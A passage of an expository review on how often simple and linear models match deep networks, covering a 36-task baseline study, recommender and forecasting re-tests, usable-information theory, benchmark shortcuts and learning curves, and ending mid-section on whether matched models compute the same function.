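The tasks come from open-access articles published between January 2024 and September 2026 in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals. A language model screened the abstracts for papers with a deep learning contribution, then searched the full texts for prediction tasks. Each paper supplied one task, preferably the one closest to its main claim. Each task also had to have a published score and freely available data of less than about 10 gigabytes. Ellington and colleagues stopped when they had at least three tasks in each of eight scientific fields, and they did not use any baseline results to choose them. The tasks include predicting the solubility of organic compounds, finger forces from recordings of nerve signals, and a protein's location in a cell.

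Claude Opus 5 then built the baselines, making five independent attempts at each task. In each attempt it read the task description, wrote one script and ran it once, with four processor cores, no internet access and a 30-minute limit. Of the 180 attempts, 157 produced a score and 23 ended in script errors. Each task's result is the median of those scores for that task.

The tasks use different metrics, so Ellington and colleagues put the results on a common scale that they call simple baseline strength:

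strength = (baseline − trivial) / (deep − trivial)

Here "trivial" is the score of a trivial predictor, such as one that always predicts the average. If the trivial predictor scores 0.50, the baseline 0.88 and the network 0.90, the strength is 0.38/0.40, or 0.95. The strength is 0 when the baseline does no better than the trivial predictor and 1 when it matches the network. The formula also works for errors, where lower is better, because the numerator and denominator both change sign.

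The median strength across the 36 tasks was 95.5%. The mean was lower, at 85.7%, because six tasks had a strength below 50%. Twelve tasks had a strength of at least 100%. Counting the failed attempts as zeros lowers the mean to 79.6% and leaves the median unchanged.

The share of matches depends heavily on how close the baseline must come to the network's score. The baseline equaled or beat that score on 12 of 36 tasks. If recovering 95% of the network's gain counted as a match, at least half the tasks would qualify, because the median share recovered is above 95%.

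### What a strength of 95% means

A strength of 0.95 can mean a negligible difference or a large one. For four of the tasks, the table shows the score a baseline would need to reach that strength.

| Task | Metric | Trivial predictor | Published network | Score at a strength of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solubility of organic compounds | Error | 1.102 | 0.950 | 0.958 |
| Energies of carbon-chain molecules | Error | 11.206 | 0.254 | 0.802 |
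| Effects of chemicals on gene activity | Correlation | 0.862 | 0.973 | 0.967 |
| Parts of a protein that switch between shapes | AUC | 0.500 | 0.660 | 0.652 |

On solubility, the baseline's error would be less than 1% above the network's. On the carbon chains, it would be more than three times the network's, so a chemist who needed precise energies could not use the baseline instead. The strength is the same in both cases because the trivial predictor does so badly on carbon chains that almost any sensible model closes most of the gap. Ellington and colleagues warn that equal increases in strength need not be equally useful.

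The six tasks below 50% all supply raw sequences, structure strings or atomic coordinates instead of a table of features. They include predicting the energies of molecules and how strongly DNA strands bind to each other. The baselines came close to the network on other tasks with raw inputs, including predicting which parts of an RNA molecule pair up, so simple models don't always fail on such inputs. All six tasks also had at least one failed attempt, so some of the low scores may reflect poor scripts.

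More effort might have raised the scores. On a set of nine tasks, four of which were also among the 36, the mean strength was 0.88 for single attempts and 0.96 when the model had five hours to revise its work. The difference isn't statistically significant. The comparison is also not quite fair, because only the longer runs could see the published scores in the task descriptions.

### How simple the baselines were

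The baselines took little compute to train, but most were not linear. At least 25 of the 157 working scripts used neither boosted trees nor PyTorch, and some of those may have been linear. But this count covers all the working scripts, not just those for the 12 matched tasks, so we can't use it to work out how often linear models matched deep ones.

The baselines also had help from the task descriptions, which included the network's published score for at least 23 of the 36 tasks in the main experiment. The model read the description in every attempt. The published score doesn't reveal the test labels, and a model that runs its script only once has little opportunity to use it. Advice about how to set up the problem probably mattered more. On the finger-force task, the median strength was 1.01 when the description included an instruction to fit a separate decoder for each person and direction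 of movement. Without that instruction it was 0.15, even though the model had the full text of the paper. Opus 5 may also have seen some of the papers or datasets during training.

Other features of the comparison favoured the networks. The baselines could not use pretrained weights, and the reference score was usually the best result in the paper's table. For one task on gene regulation, it was the best score from 488 configurations of the network. The two sets of biases may not cancel out, so the count of 12 could be too high or too low even for these 36 tasks.

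### Neural recommenders

Researchers have also re-tested deep networks one field at a time, which covers fewer fields but shows in more detail what went wrong. A recommender system uses people's past choices to predict what they will choose next. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) collected 18 papers on neural recommenders from four leading conference series between 2015 and 2018. They could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort, using the original code and data. They then ran those seven networks with their developers' best settings and compared them with simple methods, trying 35 settings for each simple method.

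One of the simple methods recommends the most popular items to everyone. Another, item-based nearest neighbours, scores an item by adding up its similarity to the items a person has already chosen. For fixed similarities, the score is a weighted sum of the person's history, so this method is much closer to a linear model than boosted trees are. The table shows hit rates for two of the networks. The hit rate is the share of test cases in which the item a person chose is among the model's top five.

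| Network | Dataset | Network's hit rate | Best simple personalized method | Most popular items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMN | Pinterest | 0.687 | 0.702 | 0.167 |
| CMN | Epinions | 0.420 | 0.382 | 0.543 |
| NeuMF | Pinterest | 0.702 | 0.711 | 0.166 |
| NeuMF | MovieLens | 0.549 | 0.492 | 0.304 |

On Epinions, the network beat every personalized baseline but did much worse than a list of popular items. On MovieLens, NeuMF clearly beat the nearest-neighbour methods, but SLIM, a linear model from 2011, scored 0.559.

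Simple methods could often outperform six of the seven networks. The exception was Mult-VAE, which beat all the nearest-neighbour and graph-based methods by 10% to 20% but had a much smaller advantage over SLIM. On Netflix data, Mult-VAE scored 0.376 and SLIM scored 0.375 on a ranking measure that gives more credit for correct items near the top, though Mult-VAE found about 3% more of the relevant items in its top 20.

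The re-test also found errors that had inflated some networks' results. The code for two of them used test-set results to choose the number of training passes. A third network, SpectralCF, had beaten every baseline by a wide margin on the test split its developers released, but popular items were far more common in that test set than they would be in a random split. On new random splits, SpectralCF did about as well as recommending the most popular items.

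*A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019) extended the work to 12 reproducible networks and found that simple methods could outperform 11 of them. The field's main conference added a track for reproducibility papers in 2020 (Said and Bellogín, 2026, *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems*). Even so, *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models* (2025) found poorly tuned baselines in a newer group of papers, none of which had shared the code for its baseline results.

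The rate of six in seven applies only to papers that others could reproduce. Nobody knows how the other 11 networks would have done, so the number of the original 18 that simple methods can often beat is between 6 and 17.

### Forecasting since 2022

Forecasting is the clearest test of strictly linear models. In *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022) compared five Transformers with one-layer models that compute each future value as a weighted sum of past values. One variant first subtracts the last value, and another separates out a moving average; both steps are also linear. The table gives mean squared errors for forecasts of the next 96 steps.

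| Dataset | Best linear model | Best of five Transformers | Repeating the last value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity use | 0.140 | 0.193 | 1.588 |
| Road traffic | 0.410 | 0.587 | 2.723 |
| Weather | 0.176 | 0.217 | 0.259 |
| Exchange rates | 0.081 | 0.148 | 0.081 |

The linear models' errors were 19% to 45% lower than those of the best Transformer. On exchange rates, a forecast that repeated the last known value did as well as the best linear model, so it also beat the Transformers without any training. The result was closer on hourly readings from an electricity transformer, where the error was 0.374 for the best linear model and 0.376 for the best Transformer.

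Zeng and colleagues suspected that earlier papers had credited Transformers with gains that came from how the forecasts were made. The non-Transformer baselines in those papers predicted one step at a time and fed each prediction back in, so their errors accumulated. The Transformers mostly predicted all the steps at once, which a linear model can also do.

Better Transformers soon beat the linear models in the table. PatchTST, which cuts a series into short segments before processing it, had an error of 0.360 on traffic and 0.149 on weather in results that *Self-Supervised Learning for Time Series* (2024) reproduces. But FITS, a newer model that is linear apart from a normalization step, beat PatchTST on weather, with an error of 0.143, and narrowed the gap on traffic, with 0.386.

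*How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?* (Ait Yahia, El Mahdaouy and Berrada, 2026) reviews about 35 small forecasting models and reproduces a comparison in which every model sees the same 720 past steps. The comparison covers three models that are linear apart from normalization (TimeBase, SparseTSF and FITS) and three nonlinear networks (PhaseFormer, PatchTST and iTransformer). The errors are averages over four forecast lengths. The four ETT datasets contain readings from electricity transformers.

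| Dataset | Best linear model | Best nonlinear network | Linear model's extra error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.404 | 0.403 | 0.2% |
| ETTh2 | 0.334 | 0.344 | −2.9% |
| ETTm1 | 0.356 | 0.346 | 2.9% |
| ETTm2 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0% |
| Weather | 0.227 | 0.223 | 1.8% |
| Electricity use | 0.167 | 0.160 | 4.4% |
| Road traffic | 0.410 | 0.386 | 6.2% |

If errors within 2% of each other count as a match, a linear model matches or beats the best network on four of the seven datasets. PhaseFormer has the lowest error, or ties for it, on six of the seven, but the comparison comes from its developers, who had more reason to tune it than its rivals.

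Some of these linear models are tiny. A full linear model that predicts the next four days from 30 days of hourly readings needs 720 × 96 = 69,120 weights. SparseTSF instead predicts each hour of the day from the same hour on previous days, using the same weights for every hour, so it needs only 30 × 4 = 120 weights, plus 25 for smoothing. Ait Yahia and colleagues fitted the full model and a 120-weight version without smoothing directly by least squares, which ruled out differences in training. On ETTh1, the error was 0.371 with 120 weights and 0.373 with 69,120. On traffic, the small model was only 2% worse than the full one, which suggests that the networks' lead there comes from nonlinearity rather than extra weights.

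A new paper can still repeat the 2022 result by comparing linear models with older networks. In *UrbanAI 2025 Challenge* (2025), a linear model forecast temperatures with a test error of 0.522, against 1.437 for a Transformer. The networks in that comparison were the original Transformer, Informer and Autoformer, all from 2021 or earlier.

The largest forecasting models now train on huge collections of time series and then predict new ones without further training. TimesFM-3, which Google released in August 2026, has 330 million parameters. *Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) compared it with classical methods such as ARIMA, which forecasts from weighted sums of past values and past errors. The comparison used 7,200 simulated series because most public datasets have appeared in the training data of at least one of these large models.

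Neither side won overall. TimesFM-3's error was at most 1.31 times the best method's in every scenario, while each classical method's error was at least 2.2 times the best in at least one scenario. When the data came from a seasonal ARIMA process and covered at least four cycles, ARIMA was 21% to 24% more accurate, as expected when a model has the same form as the process that generated the data. On 101 real economic series from after the models' documented training data, the difference between the two sides was not statistically significant, but this doesn't show that they were equally accurate.

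### Gene perturbation and the choice of metric

Ellington and colleagues also cite a result from cell biology. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested how well models predict the change in a cell's gene activity after an experimenter alters one or two genes. Five foundation models (large networks pretrained on broad data) and two other deep learning models did no better than simple baselines. One baseline for altering two genes just adds the changes that each alteration causes alone. It can't represent interactions between the two genes, which are one of the main things biologists hope a network will find.

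The argument since then has been about metrics. Altering a gene usually has little effect on most other genes, so an error averaged over all genes can favour a model that predicts almost no change. Suppose 20 of 1,000 genes each change by 1 unit. A rule that always predicts no change has a mean squared error of 20/1,000, or 0.02. A model that identifies all 20 changes but is off by 0.15 on every gene has a higher error, 0.0225. On the 20 genes that changed, however, the model's error is still 0.0225, while the rule's is 1. Miller and colleagues made a related argument in a 2025 reply and reported that deep models beat uninformative baselines on metrics that give more weight to the genes that respond. Whether a simple model matches the networks here therefore depends on whether a biologist cares about the whole profile or the genes that changed.

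### Where deep networks lead

Simpler methods, mostly decision trees rather than linear models, used to be a dependable choice for tables of measurements, but that has begun to change. *Modern Neural Networks for Small Tabular Datasets* (Barkov, Schmidinger and colleagues, 2025) compared recent networks with linear regression, random forests and boosted trees on 31 sets of soil measurements. Each set had 30 to 460 samples and three properties to predict, making 93 tasks. The recent networks outperformed the classical methods on most tasks, even though small samples usually favour simple models.

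TabPFN performed best overall. It is a network trained once on synthetic datasets, and it makes predictions for a new dataset from labelled examples in its input. Barkov and colleagues cite recent general benchmarks with similar results. These results make the earlier comparisons out of date, including the 45-dataset benchmark that favoured trees. They also show the effect of the 36-task study's ban on pretrained weights, which would exclude TabPFN from the baselines.

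In some areas, no simple model performs nearly as well as a deep network. The deep network AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its sequence of amino acids, often with near-experimental accuracy. The position of each part of the protein depends on amino acids that may be far apart in the sequence, and no weighted sum over the sequence has approached this accuracy. A linear model on word counts also cannot hold a conversation or write a working program.

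People who favour simple methods accept these limits. Menzies, Srinivasan and Ganguly (2026), in *Can AI be Easy?*, present a toolkit of fewer than 1,000 lines for software-engineering problems such as choosing a server's settings. They note that the advantage of elaborate methods in their field has repeatedly shrunk in tests against carefully built baselines. But they limit their claims to tabular data with expensive labels, and do not expect them to hold for translation, writing code, vision or speech.

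### Selection effects

Published comparisons are a biased sample of all comparisons, because researchers have little incentive to report that a logistic regression lost to a deep network on image recognition. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose researchers try simple models on 1,000 tasks and match the network on 50. If they publish 40 of the matches and only 19 of the 950 failures, then 68% of the published comparisons are matches, although the true rate is 5%. The re-tests of recommenders, forecasting and gene perturbation probably have a milder form of this bias, since people tend to re-test a field when they already suspect its baselines are weak.

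Matches could also be more common among all attempts to use deep learning than among published ones. A team whose network fails to beat logistic regression may drop the project, or publish the regression without mentioning the network. Papers that propose a network therefore come disproportionately from projects where it beat whatever baselines the team tried.

Ellington and colleagues largely avoided the bias towards surprising matches by choosing tasks without using baseline results. But their sample leaves out studies with private or very large datasets, and work on generating text, images or molecules, where deep networks have some of their clearest advantages. They also stopped selecting papers once they had a set that covered enough fields and journals, so the sample isn't random even among the eligible papers.

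### What rate can be defended

A reasonable estimate is that a model that trains within 30 minutes on an ordinary processor, without pretrained weights, equals or beats the published score on about one in three tasks. This estimate applies to supervised prediction tasks with open data, from deep learning papers published in these journals between 2024 and 2026. If the 36 tasks were a random sample, the 95% interval would run from about 20% to 50%. The real uncertainty is larger because of how the tasks were selected and because nobody retrained the networks under the same conditions.

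No comparable estimate exists for linear models. The nearest figures come from popular benchmarks. With a 2% margin, linear models match deep ones on four of seven forecasting datasets. In Rubio-Madrigal and Burkholz's graph experiments, a linear layer on fixed summaries came within two points of the best network on three of eight datasets. These figures show that strictly linear matches are not rare on standard benchmarks, but they don't give a rate for the tasks to which people apply deep networks. They cover only datasets that researchers happen to reuse, and those datasets aren't all independent, since four of the seven forecasting datasets come from the same collection of electrical transformer readings.

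## Whether a match shows an easy task, an easy benchmark or too little data

When a linear model matches a deep network, it is natural to conclude that the task is shallow, meaning that it needs little more than a weighted sum of the inputs. That conclusion depends on four premises:

1. The linear model and the network have equal scores on the test set, within a stated margin.
2. The network's score is close to the best that any model could get from these inputs.
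3. A model with nearly the best score also has nearly the right rule for every kind of case in the test set.
4. The test set contains the same kinds of cases as the task, in similar proportions.

Studies that report a match usually test only the first premise. If any of the others is false, the task may be far from shallow. A match therefore has at least five possible explanations:

- The best possible rule is nearly linear, so the task really is shallow.
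- The benchmark leaves out the hard cases, or has too few of them to affect the score.
- Noise in the labels or measurements hides the advantage of a nonlinear model.
- The training data are too few for the network to learn the nonlinear part of the rule.
- The researchers trained the network badly.

### A linear model that scores 98.75%

Suppose every item has three binary inputs: x₁, x₂ and a flag. On the 95% of items where the flag is 0, the correct label is simply x₁. On the other 5%, it is the XOR of x₁ and x₂. All four combinations of x₁ and x₂ are equally common. Consider a linear model that outputs 1 when this score is above 0:

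z = 2x₁ + x₂ + flag − 1.5

Without the flag, the linear model outputs x₁, which is always correct. With the flag, it computes OR, which agrees with XOR on three of the four combinations. Its accuracy is 95% + 3.75% = 98.75%, the highest any linear model can reach. A network that has learned both rules scores 100%, so the two models match within a two-point margin. But the linear model has not learned the rule for the flagged items, and its AUC among them is 0.5, as it is for any linear model on XOR.

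Small changes to the example produce the other explanations:

- If the test set has no flagged items, both models score 100%.
- If a random 10% of the labels are wrong, the network scores 90% and the linear model 89%, so the gap shrinks from 1.25 points to 1.
- If there are only 100 training items, there is a 28% chance that none of them is a flagged item with x₁ and x₂ both equal to 1. The linear rule then fits every training item, and nothing in the data could teach the network a better one.
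- If the network is badly trained and learns only to copy x₁, it scores 97.5%, which is lower than the linear model.

### Usable information

Accuracy hides the flagged items because they are rare. A measure from information theory makes them easier to see. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define how much an input X reveals about a label Y to a particular family of models, V:

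H_V(Y) = lowest average of −log₂ f[∅](Y)
H_V(Y|X) = lowest average of −log₂ f[X](Y)
I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

Here f[X](Y) is the probability that a model f assigns to the correct label after seeing the input, and f[∅](Y) is the probability it assigns without any input. Each minimum is over all the models in V. The difference, I_V, is the usable information in bits. If V contains every possible function, I_V equals Shannon's mutual information, the standard measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For linear regression with a fixed amount of normally distributed noise, I_V equals the variance that the best linear model explains.

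XOR with four equally common inputs shows how much the choice of model family matters. Without any input, the best prediction for both logistic models and networks is a probability of ½, so H_V(Y) is 1 bit for each.

A logistic model trained on XOR does no better than one that ignores the input. Its score is additive, so the score at (1,1) must equal the score at (0,1) plus the score at (1,0), minus the score at (0,0). If the model correctly scores (0,0) at −c and both (0,1) and (1,0) at c, for some positive c, then it scores (1,1) at 3c, which is its largest score and has the wrong sign. Any positive c raises the loss on (1,1) by more than it lowers the loss on the other three inputs combined. The best c is therefore 0, which gives every input a probability of 1/2.

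The same holds for any choice of weights. The average penalty is a bowl-shaped function of the weights, and its slope at zero weights depends only on the difference between the two classes' average inputs. In XOR, both averages are (½, ½), so the slope is zero and zero weights minimize the penalty. H_V(Y|X) is therefore also 1 bit, and the usable information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits, even though the OR rule is 75% accurate.

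A network with two hidden units can compute XOR exactly. Its output is 0 or 1, so subtracting ½, multiplying by 20 and applying a sigmoid gives the correct label a probability above 0.9999 for every input. Larger multipliers bring the probability as close to 1 as we like. H_V(Y|X) is therefore 0, and the usable information is 1 bit.

Processing the inputs can also create usable information. Adding x₁x₂ as a feature raises the usable information for logistic models from 0 bits to 1, although the Shannon information stays at 1 bit. Xu and colleagues compare this to decrypting a message. The encrypted text contains as much Shannon information as the original, but a reader who can't decrypt it can use almost none of it. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the same point about a network's internal representations, which can contain a lot of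 information about a label in a form that simple models can't use.

In the example with the flag, the usable information is 1 bit for a network and 0.83 bits for logistic models, a much more noticeable difference than 1.25 points of accuracy. Training doesn't find the most accurate linear rule, because logistic regression minimizes the average penalty rather than the number of errors. With unlimited data, it would copy x₁ and give its answer a probability of 97.5%. An additive score gains nothing from x₂ and the flag, because flipping x₁ always flips the label, whatever their values.

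Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, extend the measure to single items:

PVI(x → y) = −log₂ g[∅](y) + log₂ g′[x](y)

Here g is the best model without the input and g′ is the best model with it. The average over all items is the usable information. In the flag example, logistic regression averages 0.96 bits on unflagged items and −1.68 bits on flagged ones. A negative average means that the model with the input predicts those items worse than the model without it.

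Negative values can also come from wrong labels. Ethayarajh and colleagues examined the ten hardest sentences for BERT in the test set of CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical. They judged some to be mislabelled, including "Cynthia chewed", which is labelled ungrammatical. To tell hidden structure from wrong labels, a researcher can compare the two models on the same items. If the linear model's values are negative and the network's are positive, the linear model is missing a pattern. If both are negative, the labels may be wrong, or neither model may have learned the pattern.

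### Natural language inference and partial inputs

In benchmarks for natural language inference, a model is given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must predict whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. In 2018, two groups of researchers found that classifiers could do far better than chance using only the hypothesis, which should reveal little about the answer by itself. Gururangan and colleagues got about 67% this way with fastText on SNLI, a large dataset of this kind, compared with about 34% for always giving the most common answer. The people who wrote the hypotheses tended to use words like "nobody" when asked for a contradiction.

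A model that sees only part of the input is called a partial-input baseline. Ethayarajh and colleagues measured how much usable information BERT gets from different parts of SNLI. Averaged over the three answers, the full input provides about 1.19 bits out of a possible 1.58. The hypothesis alone provides 0.57 bits, nearly half as much, and the premise alone provides almost none. With its words shuffled, the input still provides 1.11 bits, which is consistent with the small effect of shuffling on Shen and colleagues' LSTM. In a dataset of offensive posts, the full text provides 0.72 bits, and keeping only the words on a list of 50 potentially offensive ones preserves 0.49 bits.

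A linear model that matches a network on SNLI may be relying on habits of the people who wrote the dataset. SNLI would then be an easy benchmark, even though inference could still be a hard task.

In 2019, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen tested whether networks rely on shortcuts using HANS, a set of sentence pairs including many for which common shortcuts give the wrong answer. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor", although every word of the second sentence is in the first. BERT and other networks did well on an ordinary inference benchmark, but far worse than guessing on the HANS pairs where the shortcuts fail. The ordinary benchmark had too few such pairs to reveal the problem.

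### Physical networks on simple datasets

*Physical Neural Networks Need Nonlinearity, Amplification, and Suppression for Learning* (Stuhlmüller and Dijkstra, 2026) found the same weakness in much simpler benchmarks. Physical neural networks compute with physical components, such as circuits of adjustable resistors, in the hope of using less energy. A circuit of ordinary resistors is linear, yet an earlier group had reported successfully using one to classify irises by species. Stuhlmüller and Dijkstra used simulations to find out why it worked.

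An ordinary computer chooses the class whose average output is closest to the circuit's output. Stuhlmüller and Dijkstra removed the circuit and applied the same method directly to the raw measurements. The table gives the best accuracy from 25 runs.

| Dataset | Readout alone | Readout after a trained linear step | Linear classifier | Ordinary nonlinear network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 97% | 96% | 98% | 100% |
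| Penguins | 99% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Wine | 99% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| Rice | 92% | 94% | 93% | 94% |
| Wholesale customers | 90% | 90% | 93% | 94% |
| Magic | 77% | 80% | 78% | 87% |
| Yin-Yang | 76% | 76% | 74% | 97% |
| Circles | 53% | 61% | 61% | 99% |

On the first five datasets, the readout scores at least 90% without a network. This explains how the earlier circuit could appear to learn even when training adjusted its resistors in the wrong direction.

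The readout is a linear classifier, although Stuhlmüller and Dijkstra describe it as nonlinear because it computes distances. The squared distance from an input x to a class average m is |x|² − 2m·x + |m|². The term |x|² is the same for every class, so it has no effect on which class is closest, and the boundaries between classes are flat. As expected of a linear classifier, the readout fails on the Circles dataset, where the two classes are rings with the same centre and their averages nearly coincide.

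The Yin-Yang dataset has three classes with curved boundaries, arranged like the symbol. When Stuhlmüller and Dijkstra plotted the linear system's predictions, they found that it had missed the curved structure altogether, even though its accuracy was 76%, well above the 33% or so expected from guessing.

Unlike Iris, the Circles and Yin-Yang datasets can show whether a device is capable of nonlinear computation. But people designed both datasets to be nonlinear, so they don't show how often real tasks have nonlinear structure.

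### Nonlinear signal that does not improve the score

Data can also contain nonlinear structure without giving a network any advantage. Heil, Crawford and Greene (2023), in *The effect of non-linear signal in classification problems using gene expression*, trained linear models and networks on the activity of 5,000 genes in human tissue samples. Two of the tasks were to identify which of 31 tissues a sample came from, in a collection of 17,382 samples, and to identify 21 tissues in a more varied collection. Logistic regression slightly outperformed a five-layer network on both, and the five-layer network outperformed a three-layer one. The networks were slightly better than logistic regression at predicting a donor's sex.

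They then removed the linear signal. For each gene, a standard program estimated how average activity differed between the classes and subtracted the difference. Afterwards all the classes had the same average input, like the two classes in XOR. As expected, the linear models did no better than chance. The networks did worse than before but could still predict tissue and sex.

Heil and colleagues checked the method on simulated data. When the data contained both linear and nonlinear signal, only the networks could still predict the classes after the linear signal was removed. When the data contained only linear signal, or no signal, every model performed at chance after the removal. The removal therefore did not create a false nonlinear signal in these simulations.

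This check is less convincing for real genes, because the simulated features were mixtures of normal distributions. Suppose a gene is either off (0) or on (1) and is on in 10% of samples from one tissue and 30% from another. Subtracting each tissue's average turns the values into −0.1 and 0.9 for the first tissue and −0.3 and 0.7 for the second. A network could then identify the tissue from the exact value, although the original data contained only a linear signal. Some of the networks' remaining success may have come from effects like this.

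If at least part of the nonlinear signal is real, it was probably redundant for identifying tissues. A tissue may differ from the others in the average activity of its genes and in how those genes vary together. Once a model has used the averages, how the genes vary together adds little to its score. The match then shows that identifying tissues doesn't require nonlinear structure, but not that the biology lacks such structure. Heil and colleagues also note that networks might outperform linear models with unlimited data, even though they didn't on some of the largest public datasets.

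### Brain scans and learning curves

A learning curve shows how a model's score changes as the training set grows. If a network matches a linear model only because data are scarce, its curve should eventually rise above the linear model's. *Different scaling of linear models and deep learning in UKBiobank brain images* (Schulz, Yeo and colleagues, 2020) compares learning curves for brain scans with those for standard image datasets. The brain task was to sort people into ten groups by age and sex, to resemble the ten digits of MNIST. The table compares logistic regression with a nonlinear kernel model. For the brain task, the inputs are 164 measurements of brain structure.

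| Training examples | MNIST, linear | MNIST, kernel | Brain, linear | Brain, kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 71.6% | 72.6% | 26.0% | 24.9% |
| 1,000 | 86.3% | 88.2% | 31.8% | 32.1% |
| 8,000 | 89.8% | 93.8% | 36.8% | 37.4% |

On MNIST, the kernel model's lead grew from 1 point to 4, and a CNN reached 98.6% with 8,000 examples. On the brain data, the two models stayed within about a point of each other. CNNs trained on slices of the scans scored between 34.7% and 36.5%, slightly below logistic regression. The CNNs beat simpler models on MNIST and at classifying cancer in tissue images, so they were not simply faulty.

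The linear model was still improving steadily on the brain data at 8,000 people. If that sample is too small to learn the linear part fully, it may well be too small to learn a subtler nonlinear part.

Noise could also explain the match. Schulz and colleagues reduced the MNIST images to eight numbers each and added increasing amounts of random noise. The kernel model's lead shrank and then disappeared, and the curves came to resemble those for brain scans. Noise in the inputs can make the best possible rule nearly linear, as in Lin and colleagues' analysis of noisy measurements, whereas randomly wrong labels do not have this effect. Schulz and colleagues could not tell whether nonlinear relationships were absent, too noisy to detect, or of a kind their models were poorly suited to learn.

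Other researchers attributed such matches to how the models were compared. In *Deep learning encodes robust discriminative neuroimaging representations to outperform standard machine learning* (2021), Abrol, Fu and colleagues argued that these studies often use pre-engineered features, which removes deep learning's main advantage, the ability to learn features itself. They reported that networks trained on the images by standard methods could substantially outperform conventional models.

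*Accurate brain age prediction with lightweight deep neural networks* gives accuracies for predicting sex from UK Biobank scans, which Schulz and colleagues also used. With 9,841 training subjects, a three-dimensional CNN reached 99.5% and a linear model reached 88.4%. The CNN also led by about 8 percentage points with only 100 subjects, so its advantage didn't depend on a large training set.

But the linear model in that comparison used summary measurements of the brain, while the CNN used whole images. When Schulz and colleagues gave a linear model 1,024 numbers computed linearly from whole scans, it reached 98.0%, against 98.9% for a three-dimensional CNN. Most of the 11-point gap could therefore come from the features rather than from nonlinearity. In the same test, both models explained 61% of the variance in age.

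A tie between a simple baseline and deep networks can reflect the networks available at the time. *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) compared several large pretrained networks with a four-layer CNN on 41 combinations of tasks and scan types. The existing pretrained networks did not consistently beat the CNN, but a new one, Neuro-JEPA, improved average AUC by 3.7%. The CNN had 32 million parameters, so this was not a match with a linear model.

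### Does more data always favour the network?

Buckman's *Deep Learning Is Better Than Linear Regression* argues for its title's general claim using a toy task with 256 inputs, and measures error as the share of variance left unexplained. With plenty of data, linear regression on the original inputs levelled off at an error of 58%. Adding the square of every input lowered the error to 52%, and adding every product of two inputs lowered it to 33%. A small network reached 12%, and the largest reached 7%. The network beat all the linear models at every training set size, and enlarging it helped more when there was more data.

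Buckman warns that this is a teaching example and that the added features used no knowledge of the subject. The task is also strongly nonlinear, since adding products of inputs removed more than a third of the remaining error. The example shows what happens when a task has nonlinear structure to find, but not how common such structure is.

A study of a different kind of model found the opposite trend. Shrivastava (2026), in *Below what training size do deep tabular generators stop beating trivial baselines?*, tested programs that produce synthetic data, which hospitals might share in place of real patient records. The study compared three deep generators with four simple ones on eight datasets, using between 200 and 20,000 training rows. It scored each generator by the AUC of ordinary classifiers trained on its synthetic rows and tested on real ones. Shrivastava set the predictions and analyses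 before the main experiment.

The best simple generator beat every deep one in 62% of comparisons at the three smallest sizes, and in every comparison with 2,000 or more rows. On a heart disease dataset, for example, the best deep generator led 0.754 to 0.751 with 200 rows but trailed 0.770 to 0.790 with 20,000. Shrivastava had instead expected the simple methods' advantage to be greatest when data were scarce.

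This counts against the idea that the deep generators only needed more data, at least up to 20,000 rows. It doesn't show that a linear model would have been enough, because the winning methods were versions of SMOTE, which creates new rows by interpolating between similar real ones. They did well by staying close to real records, so they also leaked more about who was in the training data.

Bad training is another possible explanation. Shrivastava tried 20 settings for each deep generator but did not tune how long it trained. One of them, TabDDPM, always trained for 10,000 steps, so it trained on each row fewer times when the dataset was larger. In 81% of comparisons, the gap between the two best methods was also smaller than the variation between runs, although those two were sometimes both versions of SMOTE.

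### Tests that separate the explanations

Each explanation predicts that a different change to the experiment would break the tie:

| Explanation | Test | Expected result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| The best rule is nearly linear | Plant a nonlinear effect of known size in the data | The network detects the planted effect but gains nothing on the original data |
| The benchmark leaves out hard cases | Train and test both models on cases where the linear rule should fail | The network leads on those cases |
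| Noise hides the difference | Relabel or remeasure the same cases more carefully | The network pulls ahead as the noise falls |
| There are too few data | Retrain both models on larger and larger samples | The network's lead grows with the sample |
| The network was badly trained | Retune it, or try another design, on the same data | The network pulls ahead without new data |

The planted effect is useful because a tie means little if the network couldn't have found nonlinear structure. A researcher could, for instance, replace 5% of the labels with the XOR of two measurements and mark those cases with a flag. If the network misses this pattern, it had too little data or was poorly trained, and the last two tests can show which.

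Removing the linear signal, as Heil and colleagues did, can show that nonlinear structure exists, but a task may be solvable without that structure.

More than one explanation can be true at once. For the brain scans, changing the features and the network has already altered the result, and the learning curves show that even linear models need more data. Noise may also have contributed to the original match. Averaging repeated scans of the same people would reduce it, and if nonlinear models then outperformed linear ones, noise would be at least part of the reason for the match.

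## Whether the matched network computes the simple function

If a linear model matches a network in a fair comparison, on a benchmark with no obvious faults, the claim that the network works like the linear model could mean three different things. The two models could have equal accuracy (they are right equally often), equal outputs (they give the same answer to every input), or the same procedure (they reach their answers by the same steps). Models with the same procedure have equal outputs, and models with equal outputs have equal accuracy, but the converse is false in both cases.

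### One weight away from OR

Suppose a task has two binary inputs, with all four combinations equally common. The label is 0 at (0,0), 1 at (0,1) and (1,0), and random at (1,1), with 0 and 1 equally likely. A linear model that computes OR is right on half the cases at (1,1) and on all the others, so its accuracy is 87.5%. A network that computes XOR also scores 87.5%, and no model can do better. But the two models give opposite answers at (1,1), which is a quarter of all cases.

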